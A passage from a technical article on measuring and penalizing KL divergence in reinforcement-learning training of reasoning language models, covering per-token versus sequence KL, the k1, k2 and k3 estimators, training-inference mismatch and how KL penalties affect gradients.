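The per-token average KL can fall while the policy moves further from where it started. Suppose a policy writes 1,000-token responses at 0.02 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. After further training, it writes "Wait" where it used to stop, then checks its work for another 3,000 tokens. If the initial policy would have stopped there with probability 0.9, and the trained policy continues with probability 0.9, that choice adds 1.8 nats. The initial policy might well write similar checks after "Wait", so the extra text could add as little as 0.001 nats per token, or 3 nats in all. The total rises to 24.8 nats, but the average falls from 0.02 to 0.006. A developer who watches only the average would conclude that the policy had moved back towards its starting point.

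Length also affects how KL varies between responses from the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio of each whole summary on its number of tokens. Length explained more of the variation for their 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. The researchers suspect that models with limited capacity or a tight KL limit rely more on simple features such as length. Reasoning responses vary in length far more than these summaries.

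When a token limit cuts off a response, the chain rule still holds, but the total includes only the KL from tokens before the limit. If every response would run to 12,000 tokens at 0.01 nats per token, a limit of 8,000 tokens reduces the measured KL from 120 nats to 80. As more responses reach the limit, the total can level off while the policy keeps changing. The per-token average can shift as well. Meng and colleagues found that token-level divergence tends to rise slightly near the end of a response, which they link to answer formatting and the decision to stop, and responses that are cut off never reach that part. Hugging Face's GRPO software logs the share of responses it cut off, which is worth reporting next to any KL figure.

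An agent's transcript mixes the model's tokens with text returned by tools, such as web pages and error messages. The probability of the whole transcript is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the tool outputs. The tools behave the same way whichever policy calls them, so their probabilities cancel in the log-ratio and tool text adds exactly zero to the KL.

Software can miscalculate the KL by computing both models' probabilities for the tool text and including them in the sum. These terms are not part of the KL and can be negative. Software can also leave tool text out of the sum but count it in the length, which lowers the average. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of a 20,000-token transcript and the KL is 40 nats, the average is 0.02 nats per model-written token but 0.002 nats per transcript token. In Hugging Face's GRPO documentation, the length metrics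 exclude tool tokens, but the definition of `kl` does not mention them.

### Where in the response the policy changes

Even a correct average describes few actual tokens, because RLVR changes some positions a lot and most positions very little. Meng and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and two versions of it trained with RLVR. One was trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. Each trained model answered problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, 32 times each. The team compared the trained and base models' next-token distributions at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

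They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two. It never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while KL has no upper limit, so the results show where the distributions changed but not how much each change adds to the sequence KL. They also compared only the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, to match how they sampled. This can hide a change. If a token's probability rises from 75% to 99%, it is the only token left in both lists and the measured divergence is zero, but the true KL is at least 0.24 nats. The pattern held with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions.

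Per-token KL values near zero can also add up over thousands of tokens. If 8,000 positions each have a KL of 0.001 nats, they contribute 8 nats, which is more than the total KL of best-of-1,000 sampling.

The divergence was usually highest near the start of a response, where the model chooses its approach, and lower in the middle, although individual responses varied widely. It also became concentrated in fewer positions as training went on. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, divergence from the base model grew faster at the most-changed 1% and 5% of positions than at the rest.

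At the positions that changed most, the trained model usually promoted a token that already had a high probability under the base model. Its top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top choices at these positions had a base probability below 1%. A token with a base probability of 1% adds at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, to a response's log-ratio. A KL of several hundred nats therefore probably comes from hundreds of changed positions rather than a few very unlikely tokens.

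Sparse change seems to be a feature of RL, not of all further training. In *Sparse but Critical*, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed many more positions than RL did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports much lower token-level KL after RL than after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. In that study, RL mostly shifted words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So".

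Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions matter by swapping tokens between the models. In one test, the base model generated the response except at high-divergence positions, where the RL model supplied the next token. In the other, the models switched roles. The table counts only swaps that changed the token, in responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Run and exam | Base model with RL tokens: tokens swapped, accuracy | RL model with base tokens: tokens swapped, accuracy |
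|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%), from 8% to over 25% | 29 (5%), from 26% to under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%), from 5% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%), from 13% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%), from 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%), from 45% to under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%), from 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%), from 32% to under 4.5% |

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same group at Alibaba, includes a control in which swapping randomly chosen tokens raised accuracy much more slowly than swapping selected ones. The best selection criterion was each token's signed log-ratio, the quantity that the chain rule sums. Selecting by it matched the RL model on AIME 2024 with about 10% of tokens swapped, while the other criteria needed up to 30%.

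Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) report even smaller shares in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They compared four pairs of base and RL models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Each model always picked its most likely token. The RL model preferred a different token at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and its choice ranked about second on average under the base model. The base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as at the others, meaning that it spread its probability over more options.

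Replacing the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two models disagreed reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly, while random replacements did no better than the base model. The exact match is much weaker evidence than it appears, because when both models always pick their top token, correcting every disagreement as it arises produces the RL model's own response.

The 1% to 4% counts only disagreements about the most likely token, so it is not a share of KL either. A policy can raise its most likely token from 60% to 90%, which adds at least 0.23 nats of KL at that position without creating a disagreement. The team also counted disagreements on responses written by the base model, whereas KL depends on responses from the trained policy.

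### How much of the KL reaches the answer

In RLVR on mathematics, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, and many different responses lead to the same answer. The chain rule can separate the two. Instead of splitting a response into tokens, split it into its final answer and everything else:

KL(responses) = KL(answers) + average KL(responses that share an answer).

The last term is the KL between the two policies' distributions over responses that end in a given answer, averaged over the answers the trained policy gives. It is never negative, so the KL between the policies' answers is at most the KL between their whole responses. By the data-processing inequality, the same bound holds for any feature computed from a response, such as its length or whether it passes the checker.

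Raising a pass rate from 20% to 90% requires at least 1.15 nats of KL. The KL between the answer distributions equals this minimum if the wrong answers keep their relative frequencies. Any further KL between the responses comes from changes in how the policy reaches a given answer and how it words the response. This additional KL cannot raise the limit on reward gain, because the reward depends only on the answer. In the DAPO example, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to 45%, which requires an average of at least 0.5 nats per problem, and the responses were thousands of tokens long.

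Some of the remaining KL may come from wording that affects the answer. A model writes from left to right, so it usually has to change its reasoning to change its answer. Meng and colleagues found that many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet restoring the base model's tokens made the RL model fail. A small change in phrasing can change the rest of the response. The data-processing inequality gives the minimum KL required for the change in answers, but not how much of the actual KL contributed to that change.

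The published overoptimization curves come from experiments in which a learned reward model scored the whole text, so a change in tone, length or format could raise the proxy reward directly. KL from such changes cannot directly raise the reward when a program checks only the answer.

### Comparing a reasoning run with short-answer curves

Suppose a reasoning run produces 10,000-token responses and reaches a sequence KL of 100 nats. That is past the peak of the illustrative curve, but it is weak evidence of overoptimization. Researchers fitted the published laws to responses of at most a few hundred tokens, and α and β depend partly on how much of the KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Long responses leave room for many more such changes, so the gold reward would probably peak at a higher KL, if it peaks at all.

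Dividing KL by length doesn't solve the problem. At 0.01 nats per token, a 256-token answer would have a KL of 2.6 nats, well before the peak. Treating a 10,000-token response at the same rate as equivalent to that answer assumes the response is like 39 separate 256-token answers, each with its own reward. But the whole response gets a single reward, and neither the theory nor the experiments support that conversion.

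A low total KL is easier to interpret than a high one. If the sequence KL of a long run is 0.1 nats, the KL between the answers is also at most 0.1 nats, and the pass rate cannot have changed by more than about 22 percentage points, however long the responses are. A run at 400 nats may have changed its answers a great deal or not at all.

For such a run, the KL between answers better measures how far training has moved the outcome that the checker rewards. On problems with short answers, developers can estimate it by sampling both policies many times and counting how often each answer appears. This estimate is unreliable when the trained policy gives an answer that the initial policy almost never gave. If an answer is missing from 1,000 initial samples, its initial probability is probably below 0.3%. A policy that now always gives that answer would then have a KL of at least 5.8 nats, but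 developers can't tell from the samples how much higher it is.

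## Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the sequence KL of a language model exactly. The definition averages the log-ratio over every response the policy could produce, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of just ten tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the exact calculation is hard even for some much simpler models of language, and they expect no efficient method for neural ones. The KL at one position is easy to compute, because the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. But the chain rule requires that KL for every possible preceding text, and there are too many to enumerate.

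Any reported sequence KL is an estimate. The training software samples responses from the policy, calculates each response's probability under that policy and the reference policy, and averages some function of the two probabilities.

### k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such functions, now known as k1, k2 and k3. Let r be the initial policy's probability for a sampled text divided by the trained policy's. Then

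k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = (r − 1) − log r.

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so its average is the KL by definition, but single samples can be negative and so can the average of a small batch. k2 is never negative, but its average equals the KL only approximately, and only when the two policies are close. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over samples from the trained policy, r averages 1 as long as that policy can still produce everything the initial policy could, so the extra term leaves the average unchanged. k3 is never negative, because log r is never larger than r − 1.

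In the earlier example, training moves the probabilities of A and B from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a KL of 0.368 nats.

| Sampled token | Probability under the trained policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.659 | 0.337 | 0.674 |

k1 and k3 have the right average, while k2 is 23% too low. k3 is slightly noisier than k1 here, although Schulman introduced it to reduce noise.

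His tests used two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and ten million samples. When the means differed by 0.1, the KL was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. When the means differed by 1, the KL was 0.5 nats, and k2 and k3 were only slightly less noisy than k1. The standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true KL, and k2 overestimated the KL by 25%. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found a similar pattern in a small simulation. k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1 when there were few samples, but k2's error stopped shrinking at large sample sizes because of its bias.

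If a response has two tokens, each chosen independently with the probabilities above, the sequence KL is 0.736 nats. The software can apply a formula to each token and add the results, or apply it once to the probability of the whole response. The two methods give the same number for k1, because logarithms add, but not for k3. The trained policy writes BB once in 100 responses. For that response, the token values add up to 4.8, but the whole-response ratio is 25, which gives 20.8. Over all responses, both methods average 0.736, with a standard deviation of 0.95 for the token sum and 2.0 for the whole response. In a sample with no BB, the token sum averages 0.70 and the whole-response version 0.53.

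### Whole responses with a large KL

The log-ratio of a long response is a sum of thousands of token terms, so a normal distribution is a natural first approximation. Its mean is the sequence KL, K. If its variance is v, the average of r is exp(−K + v/2). That average must be 1, so v = 2K.

This assumption determines how all three estimators behave on whole responses. k1 has variance 2K. The average of k2 is half the mean square of the log-ratio, or K + K²/2. The ratio r has variance exp(2K) − 1, and k3, which also contains the log-ratio, has variance exp(2K) − 1 − 2K. These formulas reproduce Schulman's results at 0.005 and 0.5 nats.

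| True sequence KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Average of k2 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 60 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 14 | 5,100 | about 10⁴³ |
| 400 | 28 | 80,400 | about 10¹⁷⁴ |

k1 becomes noisier as KL grows, which is why Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, count the growth of this variance with length as an obstacle to using a whole-response log-ratio as a training signal. For measurement it matters much less, because the noise grows only as the square root of K. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 0.14 nats at a KL of 10 nats, and 0.9 nats, or 0.2%, at 400.

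Whole-response k2 is useless here because it greatly overestimates the KL. For a policy at 10 nats, it would give 60 nats. The illustrative RL curve peaks at 54.6 nats, so k2 would place the policy past the peak when it is actually well before it. Sampling more responses would reduce the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

k3 is less noisy than k1 only below about 0.63 nats. At larger KL its average depends on responses that almost never appear. Half of the average of r comes from responses with a log-ratio below −K, meaning that training has made them less probable by a factor of more than exp(K). At 10 nats, only about one response in 250,000 is like this. A sample of 1,000 typically captures about a tenth of the average of r, so k3 comes out about 0.9 nats too low. As K grows, the sampled r shrinks towards zero and the shortfall approaches 1 nat, which is a tenth of the KL at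 10 nats but hardly matters at 400. The exception is a sample that does include one of the rare responses, which can then produce an absurdly high reading.

Amini and colleagues measured these effects on real text. They took a GPT-2 model trained on movie reviews, fine-tuned it with DPO to write positive ones, and estimated the KL between the two versions from 4,000 responses to each of 512 short prompts. k1 averaged 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one response at a time. If each estimate averages over the 512 prompts, the normal approximation gives a standard deviation of √(2 × 6.76/512), which is also 0.16. Whole-response k3 averaged 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large values came from negative reviews that the model had been likely to write before fine-tuning. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but responses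 missing from the sample would also lower it.

They also multiplied the r − 1 term in k3 by the constant that minimizes the variance, instead of by 1. This removed the bias, but the standard deviation was 0.16, the same as k1's. The two match because, under the normal approximation, the best constant is 2K/(exp(2K) − 1), which is 0.58 at 0.5 nats but 0.00002 at 6.76 nats, where the best version of k3 is almost exactly k1.

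### Adding up token estimates

Training software usually avoids the problems with whole-response k3 by estimating the KL at each token and adding the results. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study the token-level forms of k1 and k3 because these are the most common in practice. (They are mainly interested in the estimators as training penalties, where the choice also affects what the model learns.)

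Suppose a developer samples a million tokens and the KL is 0.001 nats per token. The total KL is 1,000 nats, and the k1 estimate of it has a variance of 2,000, so the standard error is 45 nats, or 4.5%. That is accurate enough for most purposes. On the same assumptions, token-level k3 has an error of 0.14% and token-level k2 has a bias of 0.05%, so both would look like clear improvements on k1.

That advantage assumes that every token changes a little, but Meng and colleagues found that RLVR concentrates its changes in a few positions. Suppose each response has 200 changed positions where the initial policy gave two tokens equal probability and the trained policy picks the second only once in a million times. The KL is log 2 per position, or 139 nats in total. A sample of 1,000 responses contains 200,000 such positions, and there is an 82% chance that the second token never appears. If it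 never appears, k1 gives 139 nats, k2 gives 48 and k3 gives 39. If it appears once, its ratio of 500,000 adds 500 nats to the k3 average. The shortfall of up to 1 nat in whole-response k3 occurs at every changed position when k3 is computed per token.

k1 can't fail in this way, whatever the two policies are. If a response has a log-ratio below −a, the trained policy gives it less than exp(−a) times its initial probability. The initial probabilities sum to at most 1, so the trained policy produces all such responses together with probability below exp(−a). Large negative values of k1 are therefore too rare to matter much, while k3 exponentiates them.

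k1 can still be noisier than the 4.5% in the million-token example. If all the KL came from raising tokens from a probability of 0.01% to 1%, the variance would be 5.8 times the KL instead of twice, and the error would be 7.6%. Differences between prompts can matter more. A million tokens might be only 100 responses of 10,000 tokens, averaging 10 nats each. If the KL is 20 nats on half the prompts and zero on the other half, the standard error is 11%. Longer responses don't reduce this part of the error, but more prompts do.

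### Using the full next-token distribution

k1 uses only the probability of the token that the policy happened to choose, although both models output probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues propose calculating the exact KL at each position of a sampled response and adding these up. Statisticians call this kind of improvement Rao-Blackwellization: wherever part of an average has an exact formula, use the formula instead of a random draw. The preceding text is still a sample, so the result is still an estimate, but it has the right average and is never negative. In the example with 200 changed positions, it reads 139 nats whether or not the second token ever appears.

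In the movie-review experiment, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response at a time, and from 0.07 to 0.05 with five. The variance fell by about half, the same improvement as sampling twice as many responses.

Amini and colleagues point out that the extra arithmetic is less than the model already does to produce its next-token probabilities. Storage is the practical difficulty. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 10,000-token response has 1.5 billion next-token probabilities per policy, so the software has to process them in pieces. Developers also can't calculate this estimate later from logs that contain only the sampled tokens' probabilities.

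According to a published theorem, the variance of the Rao-Blackwellized estimate never exceeds that of k1. This is true for a single token but can fail for a whole response. Suppose the initial policy starts its responses with A or B equally often. All responses that start with A pass the checker, and one in nine of those that start with B does. The filtered policy, which keeps only the passing responses, starts with A 90% of the time. Filtering raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor, 1.8, so k1 is exactly 0.588 nats for every response. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.368 for responses that start with A and 2.565 for those that start with B. Its mean is also 0.588, but its standard deviation is 0.66. Trained policies are rarely this close to the filtered one, so the measured halving of variance is probably a better guide to what happens in practice. Both estimates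 are easy to calculate on the same responses, which allows a direct comparison of their spread.

### Responses from an older policy

Even with k1 and unlimited samples, the KL estimate can be wrong because the responses or the probabilities come from the wrong policy.

Many large training systems are asynchronous: some machines generate responses while others update the weights, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. If the software then averages the current policy's log-ratio over these responses, the result is

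KL(old policy ‖ initial policy) − KL(old policy ‖ current policy).

Suppose the first term is 81 nats and the second is 1 nat. The logged value will be 80 nats, however many responses it averages. If log-ratios are normal and training has kept moving the policy in the same direction, distances in d add up. The old policy is at d = 9 and the latest updates add 1, so the current policy is at d = 10, or 100 nats, and the logged value is 20% too low. If the latest updates are unrelated to the earlier changes, the true KL is 82 nats and the logged value is only about 2% too low.

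In the extreme case, the sampler still has the initial weights, so the first term is zero and the estimate is negative. It falls further as the policy moves away from the initial policy. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained small models with a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout 40 training steps.

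Amini and colleagues give the exact correction, which multiplies each response's value by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For whole responses, these weights vary too much to be useful. If the KL divergence between the two policies is κ nats and the log-ratios are normally distributed, the variance of the weights is exp(2κ) − 1. At 1 nat, a weighted sample is as informative as an unweighted sample 14% of its size. In a 10,000-token response, the KL divergence reaches 1 nat when the average is only 0.0001 nats per token.

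Shah and colleagues note that training systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio instead. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this corrects the probabilities of the next token but not of the text before it. The estimate still covers only the contexts that the old policy reached. In experiments by Li and colleagues, some policies collapsed without any sign of it in the KL measured on the old sampler's contexts. They also found that the weights became unreliable earlier than theory predicted. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below half at step 11, three steps earlier than expected under the normal approximation, because the ratios had a heavy tail.

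The simplest fix is to save a checkpoint and sample new responses from it for the measurement. A developer who has only the old responses can use the probabilities the old policy assigned to them and report the result as the KL of that older checkpoint.

### Mismatch between sampling and training software

The same weights can give different probabilities in different software. Most systems generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and calculate gradients with separate training code, which rounds numbers at different points and adds them in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two kinds of software on identical Qwen3-8B weights and finds positions where even the most likely token differs.

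Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured the gap with token-level k1. They sampled responses with vLLM and recalculated the probabilities with Hugging Face's Transformers library, using the same weights in the same 16-bit format. The KL between the two was 0.00065 nats per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 0.00074 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.00038 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over a 10,000-token response, these add up to 6.5, 7.4 and 3.8 nats between two copies of the same model. Using higher precision for some intermediate steps reduced the gap by 9% to 25%, but removing it completely requires identical arithmetic on both sides. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), the KL between the training and inference engines stayed above zero throughout an ordinary training run and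 was exactly zero once both used matching routines.

How much of this gap enters a KL estimate depends on where the probabilities come from. If the policy's probabilities come from the inference engine, which recorded them during sampling, and the initial policy's come from the training code, the whole gap counts as KL. An untrained model that writes 10,000-token responses then appears to be several nats from itself. This error is small for a run at 400 nats, but it adds between 38% and 74% to the KL of a run at 0.001 nats per token. If the training code computes both sets of probabilities, the gap largely cancels, provided that the rounding errors are unrelated to what the policy has learned.

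To check for this error, a developer can run the whole measurement on the initial policy, where the measured KL should be zero. One check at the start may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that the numerical gap stayed about constant, but they kept their runs short so that they measured only training that had not collapsed. When runs by Ke and colleagues collapsed, the gap rose as accuracy fell, and it rose sharply for the DeepSeek model.

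Sampling settings can also change which policy the figure describes. Li and colleagues list several causes of mismatch that have nothing to do with arithmetic:

- Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens at each step, so the probabilities in the log may not be the ones that the sampler used. In the A/B example, a sampler that drops B always writes A, and k1 reads 0.588 nats instead of 0.368.
- Turning tokens into text and back can produce a different sequence of tokens from the one that the policy wrote.
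- Some systems filter responses by reward or postpone long ones to a later batch. The remaining responses are no longer a fair sample, and leaving out long ones will usually lower the sequence KL.

### KL from the wrong reference

Training logs often include the KL between consecutive policies, which is easy to mistake for KL from the initial policy. The KL between consecutive policies is usually tiny, so the k2 and k3 estimators work well for it. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces PPO's limit on each update to TRPO, an earlier algorithm that constrains this KL directly.

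Adding up the KLs between consecutive policies doesn't generally give the KL from the initial policy. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates of 0.01 nats each, and log-ratios are normal. If the updates are unrelated, the policy ends up 10 nats from where it started. If they all push in the same direction, the square root of the KL grows by 0.1 each time and reaches 100, so the KL is 10,000 nats. If they cancel out, the policy ends up back where it started, even though the logged consecutive KLs are the same as in the other two cases.

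### What a KL figure has to state

A KL figure is usable as a position on the published axis only if it comes with the following information:

- The estimator, and whether the software applied it to tokens or whole responses. For long responses, k1 or the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is the safest choice. A large difference between k1 and token-level k3 on the same responses is a sign of sparse, heavy-tailed changes.
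- The policy that wrote the responses, including the checkpoint, the temperature, any top-p setting and any filtering. It should be the same policy whose KL the figure reports.
- The reference policy, which has to be the initial policy, and the software that calculated each set of probabilities. The reading for the initial policy against itself should accompany the figure.
- Whether the figure is a sum over the response or an average per token. An average also needs the mean response length and the averaging method, and either kind needs the length limit and the share of responses that reached it.
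- The number of prompts and responses, and a standard error calculated from the variation between prompts. Treating every token as an independent sample can make the error look much too small.

Converting KL to d = √KL halves any small percentage error, so a run at 400 ± 20 nats is at d = 20 ± 0.5. Sampling error therefore rarely makes it hard to place a long run on the curve. But using the wrong estimator, reference policy or averaging method can change the KL estimate by a factor of ten or more, and the standard error does not reflect this.

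## Runs without a KL penalty and runs that change the reference model

Gao and colleagues drew the published RL curves from runs with no KL penalty, and they always measured KL from the initial policy. Reasoning runs often add a small penalty, and some replace the reference policy several times. Both choices affect whether a run's KL can be compared with the published curves, even if it is measured accurately.

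### What a penalty changed in the 2022 experiments

A KL penalty has a coefficient, λ, which is the amount of reward the training objective subtracts per nat of KL. (Papers usually call it β, but the gold reward laws also use β for a constant.) *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied this coefficient in one set of runs, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With larger coefficients, KL levelled off during training, and so did the gold reward. But at any given KL, the gold reward was the same for every coefficient, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early.

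The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, as one would expect if it discourages changes that raise KL without raising the proxy reward. The gold reward didn't improve, so the extra proxy reward came entirely from the proxy's errors. This is why Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their other experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it at only one policy size and one proxy size.

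A penalized run settles where one more nat brings in as much proxy reward as the penalty takes away. If the gain follows ρσ√(2K), this happens at

K = ρ²σ²/(2λ²).

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the KL levels off at 4.5 nats for a coefficient of 0.1, 18 nats for 0.05, and 450 nats for 0.01. Halving the coefficient quadruples the final KL. A flat KL curve shows that the penalty offsets any further gain in proxy reward, but the gold reward may have peaked long before or may still be rising.

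### PPO still limits each update

A run with λ = 0 can still drift slowly. PPO compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under a recent version of the same policy. Once the ratio leaves a set range, moving it further in the same direction no longer increases the objective. Gao and colleagues describe this clipping as an implicit penalty on the KL between the recent policy and the current one. It makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly, although it doesn't use the initial policy.

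If the range allows a token's probability to rise by a factor of 1.2 per round of updates, raising a token from 1% to 50% takes about 22 rounds. With a limit of 1.4, it takes about 12. The limit slows the change but doesn't cap the total, so a long enough run can reach any KL.

Gao and colleagues found that this implicit limit led to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. Their curves without a penalty therefore come from PPO with a particular limit on each update. GRPO and DAPO use the same kind of limit, but DAPO lets probabilities rise further in each round. Nobody has repeated the 2022 sweep with DAPO's looser limit, so it is unclear whether loosening it would leave the gold reward curve unchanged, as the explicit penalty did.

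### Reasoning recipes that dropped or weakened the penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. Shah and colleagues say DAPO omits it so that the model can explore further from its starting point and training uses less memory. The penalty uses more memory because it requires a second model, the reference policy, to score every response. Prime-RL, an open-source training library, also appears to have removed its KL term.

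Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the penalty in a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their paper, *Scaling Up RL*, lists DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's Open Reasoner as recipes whose developers argue for removing it, because a model naturally moves away from its starting point when it learns to reason at length. The NVIDIA team thinks this argument applies mainly to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. Its own model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and could already write coherent chains of reasoning before the run.

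The team set λ to 0.0001. In its comparison runs, plain GRPO without a penalty led to entropy collapse, in which the model concentrated its probability on a few options early and stopped exploring. The small penalty and DAPO's looser limit on probability increases each reduced this problem, and the final recipe used both.

Penalties in other reasoning runs are larger but still small. DeepSeek-R1 used λ = 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in runs with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that divides the training signal by a fixed length instead of each response's length.

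These coefficients are hard to compare because each may multiply either the total KL of a response or the average per token. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) puts the KL term outside the average over tokens in its objectives for PPO and Dr. GRPO, and the notation does not make clear which kind of KL it is. With 5,000-token responses, the same coefficient is 5,000 times as strong if it multiplies the total instead of the average.

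If the penalty applies to the total KL and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a KL of 400 nats incurs a penalty of 0.04 at λ = 0.0001. A rise of four percentage points in the pass rate offsets that. At λ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.4. These figures are approximate because GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of responses.

In theory, even the weakest penalty should keep KL very low when rewards are pass/fail. The best policy for any λ above zero lies between the initial policy and the filtered one, so its KL is at most log(1/p), or 1.6 nats at a base pass rate of 20%. Moving to the filtered policy would raise the penalized reward of a run at 400 nats with λ = 0.001 by about 0.4. Training may miss this gain because the network cannot represent the filtered policy, as Dymetman argued. Another reason is that the penalty, as software implements it, often pushes the policy in some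 other direction.

### An unbiased estimate can push the wrong way

Training changes the policy by following a gradient, the direction in the model's weights that raises or lowers some quantity fastest. A KL estimator can be correct on average even when its gradient is not. Tang and Munos call this a common pitfall and found it in popular open-source code.

The problem arises because a change in the weights affects KL in two ways. It changes how often the policy produces each response, and it changes the log-ratio of each response. Software usually accounts for only one of the two, depending on where it puts the penalty:

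- In the reward, the software subtracts λ times the estimate from the response's score and treats the estimate as a fixed number. Training then makes responses with high estimates rarer.
- In the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, the software differentiates the estimate itself and treats the sampled responses as fixed.

In the earlier example, training raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. k1 is then positive for A and negative for B, so including a k1 penalty in the reward lowers it for A and raises it for B. This shifts probability back to B, towards the initial policy. k3 is much larger for B than for A, so a k3 penalty in the reward makes B even rarer and moves the policy further from where it started.

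The results are different when the penalty is in the loss. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, because the small push against A on nine samples out of ten cancels the large push in the other direction on the tenth, so the penalty only adds noise. The gradient of k3 averages to the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL in the opposite direction. This pulls the policy back toward the initial one, but the pull is strongest when the policy abandons old responses.

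The table gives the average push on A's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A positive push moves A's probability back towards 0.5. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models with each version.

| Penalty | A at 0.6 | A at 0.9 | A at 0.99 | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct gradient) | 0.097 | 0.198 | 0.045 | Stable, with the best scores |
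| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.490 | Stable, with lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | −0.445 | Partial or complete collapse |

When the policy has barely moved, using k3 in the loss gives nearly the correct gradient, but at 0.99 the gradient is about eleven times too large.

Adding the rows for k3 in the loss and k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient, because together they cover both effects. k2 is the opposite of k1. Its estimate is biased, but Tang and Munos show that its gradient in the loss is correct for a single choice. An estimator that reports KL well can therefore be useless as a penalty, and vice versa.

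Tang and Munos consider the effect of k3 in the loss accidental. It comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which is there only to reduce noise, and its strength is proportional to that term's coefficient. In the movie-review experiment, a coefficient of about 0.00002 minimizes the noise. Using it would make the penalty 50,000 times weaker, and a developer might see no difference in the logged KL estimate.

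Penalizing KL in the wrong direction also changes which policy is optimal. Suppose a checker passes 20% of the initial policy's answers and λ is 0.1. The best policy under the correct penalty passes 99.98% of the time, at a KL of 1.6 nats, while the best policy under a penalty on KL in the opposite direction passes 92% of the time, at 1.2 nats.

Long responses add a further error because most software computes the penalty separately for each token, ignoring how a token affects the KL of later ones. In the earlier example of a policy that learned to write "Wait" and then continue for 3,000 tokens, a token-level penalty in the loss applies to the choice of "Wait" and to changes in the text that follows, but the penalty on "Wait" doesn't include the later KL that it leads to.

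### How much the choice of penalty matters

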